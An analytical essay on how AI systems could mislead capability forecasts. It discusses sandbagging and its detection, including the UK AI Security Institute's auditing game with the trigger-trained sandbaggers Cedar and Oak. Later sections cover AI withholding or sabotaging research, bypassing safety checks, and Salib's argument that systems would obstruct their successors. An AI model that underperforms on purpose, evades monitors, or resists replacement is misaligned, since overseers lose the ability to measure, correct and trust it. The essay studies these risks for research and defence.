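The main argument against Carlsmith's hypothesis is that training needs successful examples to learn from. If every attempt to hack the computer fails, training has nothing to reward, and nobody can write out a correct solution for the model to copy. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do.

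A model might still avoid sandbagging on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate, because it can't be sure which tasks those are. People can get help from other AI systems and may know more than the model thinks. If it fails at something they can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstration, and that training might change the aims it was sandbagging to protect. The model's uncertainty is a less secure basis for an upper bound than training, because it shrinks as models get better at judging what people know.

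Readers of the post raised further difficulties. One described a secret slogan that copies of a model would use to coordinate a rebellion. People could check whether a model had revealed the slogan by seeing how other copies reacted, but the model could avoid ever saying it, and random variation in its output would never produce it. Another reader suggested that a very intelligent system could produce fake solutions more convincing than real ones. Tasks where it could do this would not be checkable in the intended sense, so the hypothesis would still hold but apply to fewer tasks.

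A third objection is that the hypothesis is true by definition if a model counts as able to do a task only when a little training gets it to. One proposed fix sets separate limits for what counts as an ability and for how much evaluators may spend to elicit it. A model can do a task if at most 1,000 demonstrations would be enough to get it to, whether or not anybody is able to write them. Evaluators may spend far more on their attempt, perhaps 1% of what the model's original training cost. At that price, eliciting 1,000 separate abilities would cost ten times as much as the original training, so evaluators would have to train against sandbagging on a few abilities and hope that the effect spread to the rest.

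Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. The exceptions matter a lot to a forecaster, because if nobody can tell in advance whether a task is an exception, a system's failure on a test of that task is weak evidence that the system can't do it.

### When training reveals what a system can do

The rule that comes closest to giving an upper bound is in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely. Under this rule, training a model on good demonstrations raises its performance to the level of the demonstrations or to the highest level the model can imitate, whichever is lower.

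Suppose developers train a model on the moves of chess grandmasters. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level before the training too. If it now plays as well as one, it may have been much stronger all along, so the test gives only a lower bound. Training on human demonstrations can therefore show that a system is below human level, but not how far above human level it is.

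Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the several conditions that the rule needs. One is that people can demonstrate or judge work at least as good as the model's best. They can work somewhat above their usual level by taking longer, for example by spending a week on a task that a model does in five minutes. But the best method for a model may differ from the best method for a human. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than it could.

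The training tasks must also be similar enough to the test tasks that a model that holds back in the test would have held back in training too. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on the task of colluding with other systems, and that task is in the test half, training would not correct this. A low score on collusion would then be no evidence that the model is unable to collude.

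Finally, the training has to remove the underperformance. Redwood Research thinks this is likely when good demonstrations exist, because "do not sandbag" is simple to learn. It is less likely with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, because if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that specially trained models could keep an ability hidden despite reinforcement learning meant to elicit it, but training on example solutions quickly recovered the ability.

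Evaluators who can't train a model may try to show that it is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence: the model can't come up with sandbagging as a strategy, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks normal. The first is hard to claim now that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has planned wrong answers in a biology test. The second is circular for a forecaster who needs the scores to extend the trend, and the trend would stay smooth if concealment grew steadily.

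The third kind of evidence is more promising because a model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have scores that stand out on those tasks, and one that sandbags on many gives developers more chances to train it to stop. In 2025, researchers in Britain and the United States tested how well evaluators can spot signs of sandbagging.

### An audit of sandbagging models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A "red team" prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious and padded the third, a small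 model, to make it seem larger.

A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbaggers. To classify a model correctly, they had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model at most 50%. In the first phase they had 160 hours of work and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second they had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

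| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

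The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. In each phase it missed one of the two sandbaggers. It raised false alarms about all three benign models in the first phase, and about two of them after training. At the end of the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed, was fit for release. With so few models and a single blue team, these results can't be read as general error rates, and the scoring rules probably encouraged the team to overstate its probabilities.

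Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. In an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers had learned from instructions to underperform, one of them made obviously deliberate errors and the blue team caught it with no false alarms. Varying the prompts was no more reliable, because some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers.

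Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. The blue team had trained its probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave a strong signal for Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training a model on a single correct solution to a test question worked best. It brought both sandbaggers up to at least their full performance on every task where they had held back, although the researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. Training on one kind of task and testing on another exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score. Evaluators therefore can't assume that removing sandbagging on a few abilities will remove it on the others.

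Training was less useful for telling which models had been sandbagging. It also raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the hidden trigger raised it by only 13. The additional gain may have come from ability that nobody had brought out before, or from something the model learned from the example.

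The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detecting sandbagging still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Detection matters less to a capability forecaster, because training corrects a score that is too low whether the cause was sandbagging or poor prompting. The forecaster can use the score after training without knowing why the earlier one was low.

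This result warrants caution. It may be easier to draw out the full ability of a model trained to underperform when it sees a trigger than that of a model that sandbags to protect its own aims. But a model that has to work out when and how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Both sandbagging models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and every test had clear right answers.

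### Upper bounds a forecaster can use

Nobody has shown that models deliberately underperform on ordinary capability tests, so all this effort may seem premature. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, would wait for stronger evidence. Kovařík and colleagues reply that some research should start early because scheming might go unnoticed and remedies take time.

The reply is a convincing case for research, which takes little effort compared with the harm from the mistakes it could prevent. It doesn't mean forecasters must lower every current score. But the absence of known cases of sandbagging is weaker evidence than it seems, because a blue team looking for sandbagging with 160 hours to spare passed Cedar as safe. Training on solutions is a better reason for confidence because it doesn't depend on detecting sandbagging.

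The most reliable upper bounds come from tasks that people can both check and demonstrate, such as exam questions and small programming problems. An evaluator trains the model on a few correct solutions, tests it on similar questions, and takes the higher of its scores before and after training. If the model still does worse than the solutions it learned from, it probably can't do better. Outside testers can do this only if the developer lets them train the model, and developers often don't.

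Tests on software projects that take a person hours or days can also set an upper bound on what a system can do, but a looser one. Worked solutions for training are expensive and scarce, and a human approach may not suit the model. A forecaster should add a margin for ability that the training failed to bring out.

People can check the results of some tasks that they can't demonstrate, such as finding an unknown security flaw or proving an open theorem. Success on such a task proves that the system can do it, but failure is only weak evidence that it can't. When people can't reliably check the result either, as with choosing a research direction, a low score puts no upper bound on what the system can do. Many of the milestones that forecasters care about most, such as AI that outperforms the best human researchers, fall into these two groups.

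Even a good upper bound applies only to the system and tools that were tested. Redwood Research recommends repeating the elicitation as tools and training methods improve. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* questions how long such a safety case stays valid, since it relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful.

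An upper bound on what today's system can do can correct the starting point of a trend line but not its slope. If training on worked solutions raised a model's time horizon from 10 hours to 15, the dates in a forecast based on METR's 4.3-month doubling time would move about two and a half months earlier. Evaluators would have to repeat the training on the next model to find out whether it hides more of its ability than this one.

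## When AI systems do the research being forecast

An AI system can mislead forecasters about how fast AI is progressing through how it performs on tests. If it also does AI research, it can change the rate of progress, because the quality of its work affects how capable the next models are. Even a forecaster with perfect measurements of today's systems could then be wrong about the date advanced AI arrives.

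### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the research, and at AL5 in none of it.

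Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work described in internal records, such as Slack messages. If the models overrated Claude's contribution, the figure would be too high. But a constant bias could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the increase is more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

METR studied the effect on the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from mid-August to late October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95%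 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.2. The drop from 1.9 to 1.2 is a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose if its AI systems stopped helping. Sabotage could do more damage, because it could also ruin work done by people.

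The evidence may exaggerate the real improvement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

The result surprised some forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed research up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

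### A simple model of the feedback loop

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) shows how automated research feeds back into the forecast. Thomas Kwa based its eight-parameter model on the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

In the model, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if L is total human labour, each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f). That is twice as much labour per task as without AI when AI does half the tasks, and ten times as much when it does 90%. Kwa assumes that more work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and that AI works so fast that only human labour limits the pace of research.

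Research output, R, depends on this labour and on computing power, C:

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

The exponents α and ζ are below 1, so doubling the labour less than doubles the output. With α at 0.25, it adds 19%.

Research raises software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The exponent β represents diminishing returns. If β is 0.5, developers need ten times as much research to keep software improving at the same rate once it is 100 times as efficient.

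Better software then allows AI to do more of the research. The share f rises with effective compute (C times S) along an S-shaped curve:

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows further. For f to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between 4.5 and 67. As effective compute grows, f approaches 100% without reaching it.

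For January 2026, Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Kwa also assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses. Across many runs of the model, with values drawn from the plausible ranges, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

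The median date is most sensitive to β and 1/v. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. The other parameters have modest effects. Kwa could not usefully test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Deliberate action by AI systems could look like a change in either of the two most influential parameters, β and v. If systems did poor research on purpose, each gain in efficiency would seem to take more work, as if β were high. If they declined tasks they could do, automation would lag behind capability, as if v were low. A forecaster who fitted the model to such data would attribute the delay to the difficulty of research rather than to the systems' choices.

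Kwa's model has no term for such behaviour. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does the task quickly enough that it never delays the rest of the work, which in effect means that the systems always work as well as they can. Kwa expects every reasonable model to put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". Kwa explains what hitting a wall would mean, but not who might do the slowing. AI systems that held back their own work would fit the description, though most readers will probably think of governments or companies.

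### If systems withheld a fifth of the work

This illustration uses Kwa's formula for research output, but it is not METR's. Suppose AI systems choose not to do 20% of the tasks they could do, and humans do those tasks instead. AI then does 0.8f of the work, so the labour multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.8f) instead of 1/(1 − f). The labour exponent α is 0.25, within Kwa's range of roughly 0.1 to 0.35.

| Tasks AI could do | Labour multiplier at full effort | Multiplier with a fifth withheld | Fall in research output | Share of human work that AI could do |
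|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.67 | 4% | 17% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 53% | 95% |

The same behaviour matters little early on but a great deal later. When AI could do 99% of the tasks, people would have only 1% left if it did everything it could, but withholding leaves them with almost 21%. However capable the systems become, the multiplier stays below 5 and AI never does more than 80% of the work. A forecaster who counted the tasks AI actually did would therefore never see it reach the 99% milestone.

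If software efficiency would otherwise grow fivefold a year, withholding would reduce that to about 4.7-fold at 50%, 3.5-fold at 90% and 2.1-fold at 99%. The loss depends on the exponent α. In the last row, research output falls by 26% if α is 0.1 and by 65% if it is 0.35.

It is unclear which row is closest to the present. Kwa's figures for January 2026 correspond to the first row or less, where the loss would be far too small to show up in an estimate as uncertain as METR's. But in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A labour multiplier of 12 would mean AI could do about 92% of the tasks, and withholding a fifth of them would then reduce research output by about a quarter.

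METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In Kwa's formula, with the exponent α at 0.25, twelve times the labour produces only 1.9 times the research. That happens to match the acceleration on Anthropic's index, but other plausible exponents give values from 1.3 to 2.4.

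Suppose auditors randomly sampled the tasks people were still doing and could test which ones AI could do, for example by training a model on worked solutions. Going by the last column of the table, they would find that AI could do about one in six of the sampled tasks in the first row and 19 in 20 in the last. Open withholding would therefore be easiest to detect when it did the most damage.

If AI systems secretly did poor work, people would not know that they needed to take it over. Poor work on even a small part of the research could also do a lot of damage. In Kwa's model, the slowest kind of task limits all the others. Suppose AI could do 99% of tasks but deliberately ran experiments at half the pace that the other work required. The multiplier would fall from 100 to 50 and research output would fall by 16%, even if experiments made up only 1% of tasks. In practice, researchers could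 probably compensate a little by doing more of other kinds of work, as the AI Futures Model allows.

In this model, AI systems could speed up research by taking over work that people had reserved for themselves, but not by trying harder, because the model already assumes full effort. Suppose AI did 90% of the tasks and half of the remaining 10% were safety checks. If the systems bypassed the checks, the multiplier would double from 10 to 20 and research output would rise by 19%.

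### Whether systems would want more capable successors

Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system to improve itself if it can. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* from If Anyone Builds It gives the usual reason, that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most systems would have good reasons not to, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten them in the same way that it would threaten people. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a system acts.

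In Salib's main example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending earned the reward. The AI then uses the same reward to train a more capable version, which discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The new version makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't copy its goal into the new one because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that neither people nor the AI can interpret. Even exact copies could become rivals if each valued only the metal it bent itself.

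Modifying itself would not help the AI either. In a reply to readers, Salib pointed out that a modified system whose goals had changed would try to keep the new goals rather than restore the old ones. Existing systems also have a simpler reason to obstruct better ones, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models.

Whether a system acts on such reasons depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and making an improved AI share its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research. Making an improved AI share its goals is hardest, because most ways of building a more capable system would not give it those goals. The first systems able to improve themselves would therefore recognise the danger but be unable to remove it. Salib predicted that, "at least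 if the AIs have any say", progress would level off at roughly human-level AI.

By late 2026, AI systems could explain the danger and do much of the research, but nobody had solved the problem of giving them the intended goals. Progress at Anthropic had nevertheless sped up, mostly because of AI. This is evidence against the idea that systems in this position routinely hold back. It doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about systems that pursue their own goals and could improve themselves without people. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

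One reply to Salib is that the systems' preferences may not matter. A commenter in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively …* argues that once AI can improve itself, its makers will have it do so. Competition strengthens this reply, because a company whose systems held back would fall behind its rivals and have a strong reason to replace them. As Chalmers noted of motivational defeaters, one system willing to build successors might be enough for self-improvement to continue.

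Salib answers that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because there might be only a few systems able to improve themselves, identical copies could predict one another's choices, and systems might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also obstruct human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead to dead ends. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the number of agents is not small. Many of them may be copies of a few models, which would make cooperation easier within one company but would help much less with cooperation between rival companies' models.

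Another reply is that people can check much of the research. For example, they can measure whether a new method speeds up training, and if Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks is right, they could probably train a reluctant model to find such a method. AI systems have shown no obvious reluctance on checkable research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling 15 months later. Checking results is much less useful for judging a model's choice of what to study, because good researchers also choose experiments that fail.

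If developers reward a model for succeeding at research tasks, training also tends to remove any tendency to hold back effort, because holding back lowers the model's reward. The same training can teach a model to cheat, which evaluators have found far more often than deliberate failure. Cheating in research can affect a forecast in two opposite ways, because a false result makes progress look faster at first, then slows it down when other researchers build on the result.

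Salib's argument also applies less well to improvements that don't change a system's goals. For example, a method that produces the same outputs with less computing power raises software efficiency in Kwa's model without creating a rival with different values. Salib discusses a similar case, in which an AI improves only its hardware, and replies that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. Even so, a system that wanted to avoid being replaced by a different mind would have less reason to obstruct this kind of efficiency research.

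A system could also build a capable successor and try to shape its aims, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post accompanying the paper of the same title, warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future systems. Such actions could distort the next forecast by changing how the successor behaves in tests and how much effort it puts into research, even if they don't change when a capability arrives. Something similar could happen without any plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's concern that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as AI systems build their own successors.

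AI systems can also slow research by alarming the people in charge of it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The pause changed the course of development, but the hack would count as deliberate intervention only if the models did it to cause a pause, or if training had selected the behaviour for that effect.

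### Checking claims about automated research

AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated research, so outsiders can check it only if a company lets them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found the evidence inadequate.

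Anthropic relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. In Kwa's model, human labour is twice as productive when AI does only half the tasks.

METR still accepted the report's conclusion, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. That evidence can reveal a mistake by the company, but it is less likely to reveal that a model could do the research and chose not to. This seems very unlikely for Opus 4.6, which would have had to hold back with customers all over the world. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that the conclusion does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

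Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August, that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR later read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An outside review can correct a company's account of its own research, but both the company and the reviewer could still be wrong if the AI systems had distorted the underlying data.

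Anthropic also monitors its agents directly. Mint reports that an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A separate system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These systems look for immediate threats and for harmful behaviour that develops gradually. They are less likely to catch an agent that chooses an unpromising experiment, because honest agents do that too.

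*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that depend less on tests of the systems. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things like computing power instead of wages. A company can calculate it from its accounts without asking a model to rate its own work. If spending shifted from researchers to AI agents and progress did not speed up, the agents might be doing poor work on purpose. Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern, so auditors would have to redo a sample of the agents' research to tell which was the cause.

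## When AI systems read forecasts or help to make them

Most forecasts of AI progress are public, so AI systems can encounter them in training data or on the web. Language models have also begun to write them. A forecast that an AI system reads or helps to write could change the outcome it is about, which would make it reflexive. Economists and philosophers studied reflexive forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, with human readers in mind, and worked out when a public forecast can be correct.

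### When a published forecast can be correct

A poll that makes one candidate look certain to win may keep that candidate's supporters at home. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), critics often used such effects to argue that social science, unlike physics, cannot make accurate predictions. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon answered, in separate papers, that a forecaster can allow for readers' reactions.

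Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability f that an AI system will cause a serious accident within a year, and companies take more precautions the higher f is. If the true probability after publication is 0.8 − 0.5f, a forecast of 0.8 lowers the true probability to 0.4, so the forecast is too high. A forecast of 0.533 is correct, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 is also 0.533.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. At least one exists whenever the true probability changes continuously (without jumps) with the forecast. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must be exactly right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

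Finding the correct forecast can be harder than proving that it exists. In the accident example, a forecaster who started at 0.8 and kept publishing the latest true probability would go to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, halving the error each time. If readers reacted more strongly, so that the true probability was 1 minus the forecast, the same forecaster would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 and never reach the correct forecast of 0.5.

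There can also be more than one correct forecast. For example, a forecast below 50% might discourage investors and leave a milestone with a 20% chance, while a higher forecast might attract enough money to raise the chance to 80%. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would then both be correct. The forecaster's choice between them would determine how likely the milestone is, and checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal this influence.

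If the reaction to a forecast f changes abruptly at some value of f, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a single AI system controls whether an event happens and tries to prove the forecast wrong. It causes the event if f is below one half and prevents it otherwise. The true probability is always 1 or 0, but a forecast of 1 leads the system to prevent the event and a forecast of 0 leads it to cause the event. The forecaster's best option is to publish one half, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.9 would have an error of 0.81, because the system would prevent the event.

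Critics of Simon's proof objected to its use of continuous variables. This is a minor problem with a large human public, because people change their minds at different points and their total response is fairly smooth. It could be more serious with AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model might read a forecast the same way and all change their behavior at the same point. Their total response would then jump, as a single decision-maker's would.

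Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy of ordinary buyers and sellers, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### An agent that tries to defeat predictions

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some agents can defeat even a forecast that nobody has shown them. He called an agent "contrapredictive" if it values proving a prediction wrong more than the difference between its best and worst options. Such an agent will take even its worst option to avoid doing what someone predicted.

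Scriven also assumes that the agent is rational, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what follows from it before choosing. Suppose this information implies that the agent will choose option A. The agent can reach the same conclusion, so it chooses something else, which makes the prediction false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

If a subject might change its behavior in response to a forecast, forecasters can usually avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret. Scriven accepts this, but argues that no true forecast can be made about a contrapredictive agent, one that sets out to do the opposite of what is predicted, so there is nothing to keep secret. In his words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." A forecaster can still succeed by holding information that the agent doesn't know about.

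Predicting that the agent will do the opposite of what one expects does not help much. If there are ten options, ruling out one leaves nine. Predicting frequencies fails too, because if someone expects the agent to choose certain options 70% of the time, the agent can choose them 30% of the time.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. It assumes that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations, even though each has to work out what the other will calculate.

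The predictor and the agent can't both finish if each needs one more unit of computation than the other has. Suppose the predictor has 100 units and the agent has 50. The predictor finishes, the agent doesn't, and the prediction succeeds. If the amounts are swapped, the agent finishes and the predictor can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson conclude that for any predictor there could be an agent that defeats it, and for any agent there could be a predictor that predicts it correctly. Scriven wanted to prove the stronger claim that a single agent could defeat every predictor. An agent with unlimited computation could do so, but Lewis and Richardson deny that such an agent is possible even in principle, because it would have to be able to calculate without end.

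Their reply is stronger for a secret forecast than for a published one, which an AI system can read without calculating anything. Publishing the data and the model but withholding the date gives only partial protection, since a capable system could run the model itself. People can also reveal a forecast by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, and the driver then drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong. A company that suddenly tightened its monitoring might likewise reveal to an AI system what it expected the system to do.

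None of this makes AI systems unpredictable in general. Scriven's argument covers only agents that care more about defeating the prediction than about anything else, and he grants that much behaviour is predictable even when the person knows the prediction. A system that wanted a more capable successor would have no reason to delay it just because someone had forecast its arrival. Such a system could learn from the forecast what people expect, and may prefer that they go on expecting it.

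A forecaster worried about such systems could give a sealed forecast to a third party, who would open and score it after the date had passed. This would test the forecasting method without influencing the outcome, but planners could not use the forecast in the meantime.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

The same problem arises in machine learning when people act on a model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will soon have to return, so staff follow up and prevent the return. The model helped the patient, but its prediction looks wrong in the data afterwards. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. That prediction looks right in the data, even though the model may have harmed the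 patient.

Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in 2020. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain its central idea, a "distribution map" that gives the data the world will produce once a model is in use. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best one for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces.

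A stable, correct forecast can score worse than a false one. Suppose a milestone has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the published forecast, because higher forecasts attract investment. A forecast of 0.4 is correct and stable, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0 is false, since the milestone then has a 20% chance, but its expected squared error is 0.20, the lowest possible. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore do best by forecasting 0, which discourages investment and makes the outcome easier to predict.

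One solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid-19 epidemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. No single forecast is correct, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one leads to many.

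The forecaster can instead publish two predictions, many cases without distancing and few with it. Policy makers then choose distancing, few cases occur, and both predictions are correct. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome "forecast-invariant" given the response, meaning that once the response is fixed, the forecast does not further change the outcome's probabilities.

This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which quantities can affect which, only forecast-invariance guarantees a correct conditional forecast.

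A forecast that assumes no intervention by AI systems looks like a conditional forecast of this kind, but it usually fails both requirements. A published date can also affect the outcome through the investors and regulators who read it. And the underlying pace of progress affects both whether systems are able to intervene and whether the milestone arrives, so observing that no system intervened is different from preventing intervention. Adding investment and regulation to the condition would account for the human readers, but adding the pace of progress would come close to assuming the answer.

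Epidemic forecasters have sometimes avoided the problem by looking only a short way ahead, before a policy change could have much effect. Forecasters of AI could do the same for a model that has already finished training, but not for a milestone in the 2030s.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new opportunity to be dishonest. Suppose a strict safeguard leaves a 30% chance of a serious incident and a weak one leaves a 95% chance. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21 under the strict safeguard and about 0.05 under the weak one. A forecaster could claim that the strict safeguard leaves a 99% chance, so that planners choose the weak one. The forecaster could then expect a lower error, and nobody would find out that the claim was false because the planners would not have used the strict safeguard.

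Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally can't prevent such problems, even when the outcome is forecast-invariant. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the planners' decision turns out. This would matter for an AI forecaster trained to get a high score, but planners would need to measure the results without relying on the same system.

### Forecasts as targets for people

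So far, the clearest examples of readers making a technology forecast come true involve human readers. Gordon Moore said his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The US semiconductor industry used the law as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments could plan around the same rate of progress.

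Sarma and colleagues think that a forecast can be useful as a shared target of this kind, and that common AI timelines could help people coordinate safety research, regulation and investment. But an optimistic forecast can either speed up development by attracting money and talent or slow it down by alarming regulators. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. If those laboratories then work towards the forecasters' published date, the forecast's accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone understood the technology.

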